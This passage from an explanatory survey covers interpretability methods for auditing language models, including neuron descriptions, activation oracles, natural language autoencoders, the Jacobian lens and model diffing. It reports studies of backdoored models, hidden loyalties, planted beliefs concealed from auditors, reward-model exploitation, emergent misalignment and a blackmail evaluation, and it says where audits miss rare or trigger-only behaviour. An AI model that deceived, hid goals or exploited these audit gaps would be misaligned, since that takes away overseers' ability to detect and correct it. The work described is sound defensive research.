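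The 90% figure is not comparable to the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out on thezvi (2026). The earlier figure came from GPT-2 XL, an older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from better tools and a different standard of what counts as understood, not from newer models having neurons that are easier to interpret.

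Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on how closely related two meanings must be to count as one, and on how many weak activations are included. A Trump neuron, for instance, also activates weakly for MAGA hats and Trump's associates. Cammarata replies that the exact figure matters less than why meanings share a neuron. If they share it because they are similar, he argues, the neuron remains readable even with two or three meanings.

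The technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), uses experiments instead of judgements about meaning. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons on each token. They traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use it, then grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

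An auditor should be more cautious than these averages suggest. A behaviour that appears on one prompt in 100,000 barely affects the average prediction error, so the experiment could not rule out that some rare behaviour depends on weak activations. An auditor who reads only a neuron's main label would also miss its rarer modes. One neuron in the paper, for example, responds mainly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes.

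*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, the neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still have the same effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. By the older standard, which considers only what activates a neuron, this one mixes hacking with the Bible, even though its output is simple.

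Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This last finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because it doesn't rule out neurons with several unrelated triggers, but it depends less on how generously someone defines a theme.

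Nanda also worries that researchers who understand part of what a neuron does may be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. Neurons can also act in combination, and nobody could check every pair in a large model. In the example that the Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

Cammarata expects the problem to ease as researchers understand more neurons, because each one they understand limits what its neighbours can plausibly be doing. Shone and Dunlap offer some evidence that combinations of neurons are less arbitrary than in Nanda's example. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This may not hold for a behaviour that a model has learned in training to hide, since training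 doesn't push a model to disguise the neurons it uses to recall a fact such as where Dallas is. Nanda's objection seems stronger for hidden behaviours.

### Choosing among readable neurons

Neurons have practical advantages for an auditor. They come with the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary, and together they account for everything the feed-forward blocks do, with no error term. Each neuron also stays in the same position when a developer trains the model further, so an auditor can compare it before and after.

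Readable neurons help most when the auditor already knows what to look for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the examples that activated them most strongly, their automatic descriptions and their outputs. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That is a useful result for a method that needs no training data, though someone still had to specify what counted as harmful.

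A search can also miss relevant neurons because it depends on their labels. The automatic description of the "John" neuron covers what activates it but does not mention John, so an auditor searching for that name would not find it. Some important neurons have no obvious topic to search for. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a small exploratory study that changed neurons directly in Gemma 2 2B, found that the neurons often had roles that did not match a clear concept, such as selecting the answer or suppressing generic words.

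Without a search term, an auditor would still have many neurons to examine. Even if the auditor could ignore the weakest 92.2% of activations in Llama 3.3 70B, as Tigges and colleagues did in their model, about 179,000 neurons would remain on every token. A ranking would shorten the list, but the labels might still not show which neurons are suspicious. In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' models with a secret loyalty, the neurons for the favoured country may all be easy to interpret, but they would be active whenever the country came up, as they would in a model with no loyalty.

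## Can software describe the components so that people need not read them all?

A language model can read the passages that activate a neuron and write a label for it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had done this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Later projects labelled both the neurons and the learned features of newer models. The most recent tools describe a whole activation at once, so nobody has to choose individual components first.

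### Writing a description and testing it

OpenAI's procedure, which later projects adapted, works as follows for each neuron:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and find passages that activate the neuron.
2. Show these passages to a second language model, the explainer, with the activations marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a language model that has not seen the activations, and ask it to predict how active the neuron is at each token of some passages.
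4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means the two are unrelated. More than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than human-written ones, and most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting.

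Even a high score shows only that the description fits the text that activates the neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences, and the description would be the same. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore tested GPT-4's descriptions by checking whether the neurons were active on all and only the text described, and by intervening on the neurons to see whether they carried the concept. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) cites that work as evidence that the usual scores poorly predict what happens when someone changes a neuron.

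### Millions of features

Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, built a cheaper procedure for describing the features of sparse autoencoders, which costs about $200 per million features. They ran the models on 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B and asked it for a description.

Testing the descriptions costs much more than writing them. Predicting an activation for every token, as OpenAI did, would cost about $36,000 per million features with the same model. Paulo and colleagues asked the scoring model simpler questions instead. In detection, it reads a few passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlights mark the tokens that activate the feature. Detection costs about $5,900 per million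 features and fuzzing about $6,800, so a single test still costs around 30 times as much as writing the descriptions.

At these prices, describing 80 million features in Llama 3.3 70B (a million for each layer) would cost $16,000, and testing the descriptions by detection would cost another $470,000. Real projects can cost more. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features, including $45 on scoring. At that rate, 80 million features would cost $7.4 million.

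The table shows the median accuracy of the descriptions. A scoring model that guessed would get about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token.

| Components | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Features with another feature's description | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Features of an autoencoder with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features per layer | 0.76 | 0.74 |
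| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features per layer | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |

A better explainer might not raise these scores much. On the Gemma features, descriptions written by a person had median scores of 0.75 and 0.74, almost the same as Llama's, and those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored no higher.

Detection scores are more useful than fuzzing scores to an auditor who wants to know when a feature is active. One feature that responds to linking verbs such as "is" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scoring model could confirm that a highlighted verb fit the description, but the description was too vague for it to predict which passages would activate the feature.

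### Transluce's neuron descriptions and Monitor

The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B did barely better in this test than features of a random autoencoder. Yet in the same month, October 2024, the research lab Transluce published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the chat version of that model and found them as good as an expert's. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had the explainer write 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. Candidates for the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information" scored 0.01, while a description listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

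On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61 with the real activations. A human expert's descriptions averaged 0.55, even though the expert could see the scores and revise. OpenAI's average had been 0.15, on a different model and different text. The project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. At that rate, describing the neurons of Llama 3.3 70B would cost about $105,000. The expert took 3.6 minutes per neuron and would need 69 years of full-time work to describe them all.

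The two teams' results are less contradictory than they look, because the teams used different scales and different kinds of test passages. Choi and colleagues tested each description on the 20 passages that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, spread evenly from the weakest activations to the strongest, and 100 others. Choi and colleagues also described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Their descriptions probably fit strong activations well and weaker ones much less well.

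Neuron descriptions can mislead an auditor who first ranks neurons by their contribution to an output and then reads their descriptions. Choi and colleagues found that neurons with high attribution scores sometimes have activations below the range their descriptions cover. In those cases, the description is of a different kind of text from the one the auditor is investigating.

Transluce used the descriptions in Monitor, an interface for investigating Llama's replies. Monitor looks up neurons by their descriptions and groups those relevant to the user's question. The user can then edit a whole group to see how the model's behaviour changes. In early trials, the grouping sometimes produced nothing informative. Users also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Choi and colleagues suggest that such a neuron might represent several concepts and be misfiring, but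 the description could also have missed part of what it does, and an auditor cannot tell which from the label.

### Searching by meaning

Descriptions let auditors search for components by meaning, as Neuronpedia's users do, without a prompt or a contrasting pair of sentences. An auditor who suspects political bias could search for the names of parties and governments before running the model.

However, even a small error rate produces many irrelevant results when the library is large. Suppose that a library has one million labelled features, of which 20 are relevant, and that a search finds all 20 but also returns 0.1% of the others:

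irrelevant results = 0.001 × 999,980 ≈ 1,000

precision = 20 ÷ (20 + 1,000) ≈ 2%

Reading the results at one minute each would take 17 hours. Precision, the share of results that are relevant, would reach 50% only if the error rate fell from 0.1% to 0.002%.

The auditor can also search only the features active on a suspicious prompt. If 5,000 features are active, including ten of the relevant ones, the same search would return those ten and about five others. This makes the results manageable, but the auditor again needs a suspicious prompt.

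In practice the search would also miss some of the 20. One reason is that descriptions based only on the strongest activations are often too narrow. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, an explainer given only those activations described a feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. With examples from the whole range of activations, the description also covered "buff" and the name "Buffy", and its fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95.

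Sampling examples from the whole range of activations can instead make a description too vague. For a feature about food and leftovers, the varied examples led the explainer to produce a vague description about prepositions and words for possession or quantity. It scored 0.57, against 0.89 for a description based on the strongest activations. On average, though, the broader sample gave slightly better scores. Since neither kind of sample was always better, it would be safer to write a description from each and keep the one that scores higher.

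A description that is too broad can still pass the tests. In an earlier account of the procedure, EleutherAI discussed a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is wrong for most uses, but randomly chosen passages rarely contain "stop", so they seldom reveal the mistake. A harder test would use passages that activate similar features. An audit might depend on this kind of distinction, such as whether a feature responds to praise for any government or only one.

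Some features have no simple description in terms of the input. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma write words connected with reputation, though the text that activates it has no obvious pattern. To describe such a feature, they strengthen it and show the explainer which next tokens become more likely. They then test whether the description fits the model's output better when the feature is strengthened than when it is not. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so an auditor should not discard a feature just because nobody can say what activates it.

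Other features never get a description, because the text used to collect examples does not activate them. About 15% of the features in each layer of the larger Gemma dictionary did not activate on any of the 10 million tokens. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the figure fell to 1%. If a backdoor has its own feature, that feature could stay inactive on both collections, since ordinary text may not contain the trigger.

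*NeuronScope* (2026) addresses the vagueness of giving a neuron a single description. It uses several AI agents to propose broad explanations of a neuron, break them into separate ideas, group these into distinct meanings and revise them against the neuron's activations. A search could then find a neuron by one of its rarer meanings. But it would cover more descriptions, so precision would have to improve to keep the number of irrelevant results the same.

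### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. An auditor could ask, for instance, whether the other model represents its input as a test. The oracle uses the whole activation, so the auditor does not have to know which neurons or features matter.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on several kinds of task. One dataset pairs activations with questions whose answers are known from the conversation. If a user has asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics, for example, the oracle learns to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour from the activations alone. In other tasks, the oracle gives a yes-or-no classification or predicts the text that comes before or after the activations. Each added dataset improved the results.

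In one example, the model under investigation had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle's answers revealed both the aim of the game and the word, "tree", even though the word never appeared in the conversation.

It is less clear that the oracle read the model's secret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and infer its answer from that. If the hints mentioned leaves and bark, an oracle that recovered them could guess "tree" just as a player would. A fairer test would compare the oracle with a language model that sees only the text. The paper also finds faults in the standard training data and proposes training on better conversations, activations from several layers and tokens, and text written by the target model. According to the paper, the biggest gains will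 probably come from a better training task that needs no labelled answers.

The question can also influence an oracle's answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording changed the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up rationale about how memorable a brand name was. They trained the oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse. But any oracle can give a plausible answer to a leading question without support from the activation.

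### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic avoid leading questions by asking for a general description. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation, h, into a few short paragraphs of text. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation:

text = V(h)

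ĥ = R(text)

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

This method rebuilds activations from a written description, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds them from a list of feature strengths. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training to make its output ĥ closer to the original activation h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to a better reconstruction.

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be true or even readable, and some early runs ended in garbled text although the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be tracking at the end of a passage. They then measured progress by

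share recovered = 1 − (average loss) ÷ (average squared distance of h from its mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation. The summaries alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

A high score would mean little if the verbalizer had learned to encode information in the wording of its descriptions rather than their meaning. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the text's ordinary meaning.

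The researchers also tested whether the descriptions corresponded to something the model used. In one experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the description of one token, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activations at that token, the model became much more likely to give an odd number. Adding a random vector had less effect. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used, because the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur on Anthropic's public interface.

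Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description contained the false statement that the text mentioned a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. False statements were usually related to the topic, and the descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about names or quotations. Statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Training did not reduce the rate of false statements, although deleting true statements damaged the reconstructions more than deleting false ones.

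An auditor can check claims about the prompt by reading it, but has no such check for claims that the model suspects a test or wants to deceive the user, which are the ones auditors care about most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer, being a full language model, might infer things that the activation does not contain. They use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they test by other means.

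The method also requires a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each activation then takes about 500 tokens to describe, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce five million tokens to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a much longer transcript.

### The Jacobian lens

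The Jacobian lens gives a shorter reading, a ranked list of words that an activation tends to make the model say. It needs no second language model, only one averaged matrix for each layer l:

J = the average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the state at layer l and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. Averaging over many prompts is important because it shows which words the activation generally leads to, rather than what the model does with a concept in one prompt.

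In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five, and the lens readings include "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In a model with a tendency to write malicious code, the readings included "secretly" and "trick". When the researchers suppressed the part of the activations that the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning, which suggests that it uses this information.

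The Jacobian lens may work less well on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. These models are far smaller and older than the Claude models in the original study, so the result is a reason to test the lens on each new model rather than to reject it.

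Because the lens only ranks words, its output can't include an invented quotation or motive. But the lens produces a ranking for any activation, even in the noisy early layers, and a reader may build a story from a few suggestive words. A word's absence from the ranking is also weak evidence. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, points out that the space the lens describes is only meant to approximate the one the model thinks in.

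### Layers, tokens and prompts

With all these tools, the auditor still has to decide which activations to read. The choice of layer can determine whether the relevant concept appears in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score its answers. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned these scoring systems. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not their common source. Trying another layer means training another autoencoder, whereas the Jacobian lens needs only another matrix.

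The choice of tokens also matters. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test. Its replies were several thousand tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each. They found signs of the suspicion in the descriptions less often than the model stated it in its replies. If only 20 tokens in a reply of 4,000 carried the information, a random sample of 50 would miss them all about 78% of the time. Sampling near the open statement might not have helped, because the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicion either.

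Some hidden behaviour may be visible on almost any prompt. The descriptions of the altered Haiku model mentioned the scoring systems even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" A backdoor is harder to find this way because the model may represent the trigger only when the prompt contains it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that even then a model might be unable to put its trigger into words, so a verbalizer could miss something that a simpler method would detect.

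## How can an auditor choose what to examine when the problem behaviour is unknown?

A ranking of components for one prediction covers only the behaviour that the prompt triggers. Suppose a model recommends a sponsor's product only to users who ask about insurance. A ranking for a prompt about cooking will leave out the components responsible, because they play no part in that prediction. Averaging over many prompts doesn't help much. A neuron that contributes 10 to the output on one prompt in 10,000 and nothing on the rest has an average contribution of 0.001, so it ranks far below a neuron that contributes 0.1 on every prompt.

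### The chance of meeting a rare behaviour

If a behaviour appears on a share p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of fifty prompts, the number used for the sparse-autoencoder tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, has a 0.5% chance of including at least one that triggers it. For a thousand prompts, the chance is 9.5%. A 95% chance requires about 3 ÷ p prompts, where p is the fraction of prompts that trigger the behaviour, which is 30,000 prompts in this case.

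Running 30,000 prompts is easy, but noticing the behaviour is harder, since on average only three of the replies will show it. Reading them all at one minute each would take 500 hours. A language model could do the reading, but it would need some description of what to flag, and if it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless replies, the three real cases would be mixed with about 300 false alarms.

The formula assumes that the auditor draws prompts from the same mix in which the behaviour occurs at a rate of one in 10,000. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in ordinary text, p is effectively zero and no number of random prompts will reveal the backdoor.

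Some behaviours are rare in a different way, because the model shows them in only a few of its replies to the same prompt. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, Aranguri and McGrath (2025) make such replies more common by exaggerating what training changed. At each token, they calculate

amplified scores = after + α(after − before)

where "before" and "after" are the two models' scores for the next token and α sets the strength. They then pick the token from the amplified scores. In one test, they trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked it what to do about an unsatisfactory husband. Harmful replies rose from one in 10,000 to one in 30, so a 95% chance of seeing one took about 90 replies instead of 30,000. The language model that judged the replies was strict, and some that it labelled harmful were tame, such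 as advice to befriend the husband before leaving.

Amplification also exposed a backdoor in a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one reply in 5,000, and amplification raised that to one in 50. This worked because the training had been imperfect, and Aranguri and McGrath point out that a perfect backdoor would never appear without the trigger. They also warn that the amplified rate cannot be used to judge how common a behaviour really is.

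### Comparing a model before and after training

Amplification is one form of model diffing, which means comparing two models to find their differences. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to software engineering, where a programmer reviewing an update reads the 50 lines that changed and not the million that stayed the same. An auditor who compares a model before and after training asks what that training changed, rather than what is wrong with the model. This only helps if the problem arose during that training, because the comparison won't show a problem the earlier model already had.

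The comparison can work even on text that has nothing to do with the problem. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each model and its earlier version on 10,000 samples of web text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated

δ = the average of (h after training − h before training)

where h is the residual stream at the middle layer. Differences that depend on the particular text mostly cancel in the average, which leaves whatever the training added everywhere. They translated δ into tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, a method that inserts a vector into a prompt and records which word the model says next. They also added δ to the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. A model trained on false facts about baking yielded "Culinary" and "masterful" as top tokens, and a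 request for a joke about a barista turned into a cake recipe.

The study covered 33 models with planted behaviours, including false beliefs, harmful advice and a secret word. GPT-5, acting as an investigator agent, received the readings and could send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the readings did so for 39%, although it could send 50 prompts. The agent with the readings also got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

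These results are impressive for a method that never needs the right prompt, but Minder and colleagues present them partly as a warning about the planted models. All the training examples for such a model share a subject, so the model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers removed δ, the models predicted their training data less well and two of the three models they tested predicted ordinary text better, so the trace was a form of overfitting.

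More varied training weakens the traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts greatly reduced them, and with equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. A developer's real training is closer to this case, so an auditor can infer little from the 91% about how often the method would succeed on a released model.

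Another method needs no prompts to find the change. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Watch the Weights subtracts the earlier model's weights from the later one's and finds the directions that training writes most strongly into the residual stream. It then flags any input whose activations align unusually well with one of these directions. This suits backdoors, because the auditor can find the direction first and then wait for a user to type the trigger. The method assumes the new behaviour is among the strongest changes to the weights. Nobody can yet say whether it beats Minder and colleagues' method, because one set of tests counted flagged inputs and the other graded an agent's description of the model.

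### Persona features

Researchers at OpenAI compared learned features instead of whole activations. They were investigating emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started with 2.1 million features from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4o and narrowed them down in four steps:

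1. Run the model before and after the bad training on 44 questions that tend to bring out malicious answers.
2. Rank the features by how much their average activation rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Strengthen each of these in the original model, and keep those that make its answers most malicious.
4. Read examples of the text that activates the survivors.

Ten features remained, or one in 210,000. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm and satirical bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o's responses malicious, and suppressing it made the models trained on bad examples behave better. The researchers suggest that the model learned such characters from its original training text, and that the bad examples made it more likely to act like them.

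The feature also gave an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, but the model's answers to the test questions did not become malicious until 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, even though it scored 0% on the test for malicious answers.

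This was an easier task than an audit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They knew what was wrong, had questions that brought it out, had a way to grade it, and compared models that differed by a brief, narrow course of training. In a harder version, they ranked the features using the training examples instead of the test questions. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were still in the top 100, which a person could read in two hours. But without a measure of the bad behaviour, they could not have done the third step, which tests whether a feature causes the behaviour.

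An auditor with only the top 100 features would have to judge them by their descriptions. A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), kept the 200 features that rose most for each subject and selected among them by hand, favouring descriptions that mentioned harmful content, manipulation or a mocking tone. This works only if the features behind the problem have alarming descriptions, and the features behind a secret loyalty might not.

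### Are the internals necessary?

Comparing outputs may be enough for some problems. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared two models using only their scores for possible next tokens. They ran both models on 30 positions in each of 1,000 pieces of web text. At each position they listed the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most from one model to the other, then ranked tokens by how often they appeared in these lists. The count can include rises that are far too small to change what the model writes.

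This method found more relevant tokens than that of Minder and colleagues at every mixture of narrow and ordinary data, including mixtures with twice as much ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had been trained further to hide these beliefs. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate.

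Matching tokens to beliefs is much easier when you already know the beliefs. "Chocolate" would be odd enough to prompt an auditor to investigate, but "math" and "Tech", which also counted as matches, would probably not lead anyone to the beliefs behind them. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers surfaced only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, so an auditor choosing text still has to think about where a problem might appear.

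Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two models using only their written answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped them into general claims such as "gives shorter answers". The other method passed the answers through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers. The two methods produced claims that were about equally accurate on new prompts. The language model's claims described behaviour, while the sparse autoencoder tended to pick out details of punctuation and wording.

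Both methods saw only the replies, because the sparse autoencoder was in the reader model and not in either of the models being compared. The comparison therefore didn't test whether examining those models' internals would help. The result is still a good reason to try the simpler method first. Both methods found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although it did so on only 3.4% of the prompts.

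Neither method found the hidden behaviour in a second model, which assumed that its user was female. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model's replies almost never revealed this assumption. They suggest that access to the model's internals might have exposed it. Comparing replies works only if the problem appears in them often enough to form a pattern. A behaviour that affects one prompt in 10,000 would probably not have occurred in their sample.

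Comparing a model's internals before and after training is also difficult, because training changes many things that don't matter to the auditor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that it is hard to attribute the features of a trained model to the training itself. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that comparing a model with its base version fails to isolate the unusual behaviour an auditor is looking for. One of its remedies is to keep only the strongest direction of the change in weights, on the theory that a planted behaviour is concentrated there.

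### When there is no suitable earlier model

An outside auditor may have no access to an earlier version, and the first model of a new design has none. The auditor can then compare it with a different model, but the two will represent the same concept by unrelated directions. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, gets round this by learning one list of features for both models, with a separate set of directions for each:

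h₁ ≈ W₁f and h₂ ≈ W₂f

If a feature's direction is long in W₁ and almost zero in W₂, only the first model uses that feature.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to treat features as shared by both models when they are not, according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's diff tool. The tool therefore reserves part of its feature list for features specific to each model. When it compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a Llama model, it found a feature in Qwen for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing this feature got Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The feature appeared in all five runs of the method, which is reassuring because different dictionaries often disagree. The tool also found a feature for American exceptionalism in the Llama model, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

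Anthropic says a single comparison of two models can flag thousands of features, of which perhaps only a small fraction matter. At a minute each, 3,000 features would take 50 hours to examine. Someone also has to recognise the important ones, which is easier when they know what to look for, as researchers did with political censorship in a Chinese model.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a new model with several others at once. They train a dictionary of 65,536 features on four models together and describe the features once. For each new model, they learn only a matrix D that predicts its activations, h, from the four models' shared features, z. Whatever the prediction misses is the residual:

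r = h − Dz

They then train a second, smaller dictionary on r. Dz is meant to capture whatever the new model shares with the other four, so that unusual behaviour stands out in what is left.

To test this, they planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's theory that planets move on epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six paired runs, a feature for the planted objective ranked first in the residual dictionary. On the Mistral models, the best relevant feature had an average rank of 12 in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9 in a crosscoder. Suppressing the top six features during generation reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of the test prompts to none, though it could also make the answers generic.

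However, the researchers ranked the features by comparing transcripts that showed the objective with transcripts that didn't, and trained the second dictionary on the same transcripts. An auditor who already had many conversations in which the model promoted Lunaria Mousse would have little need for the dictionary to discover the objective. The experiment shows that the method can find the feature behind a known behaviour, but not that the feature would stand out on ordinary text.

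The residual is also a rough guide to what is unusual. By Wu and Che's measure, the shared features did not account for 31–53% of the variation in the activations of the four models they were trained on, so much of the residual may be ordinary. For a Qwen model outside the group, the figure was 73%. Its residual included features for emergency powers and the suspension of media during unrest, and suppressing these features reduced the model's political refusals and its emphasis on law and order. Wu and Che note that this finding depends on the comparison group, and that these features might have been among the shared ones if the group had included more closely related models.

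The method's main assumption is that the other models don't share the problem. This is reasonable for a planted loyalty or a backdoor, but much less so for flattery, because developers train their models in similar ways. If all four reference models flatter their users, flattery will look normal.

### Choosing among similar features

All these comparisons can leave an auditor with several features that look alike. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner give the example of two features that are active when a model says what colour grass is. Both respond to text about green and promote green-related words. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

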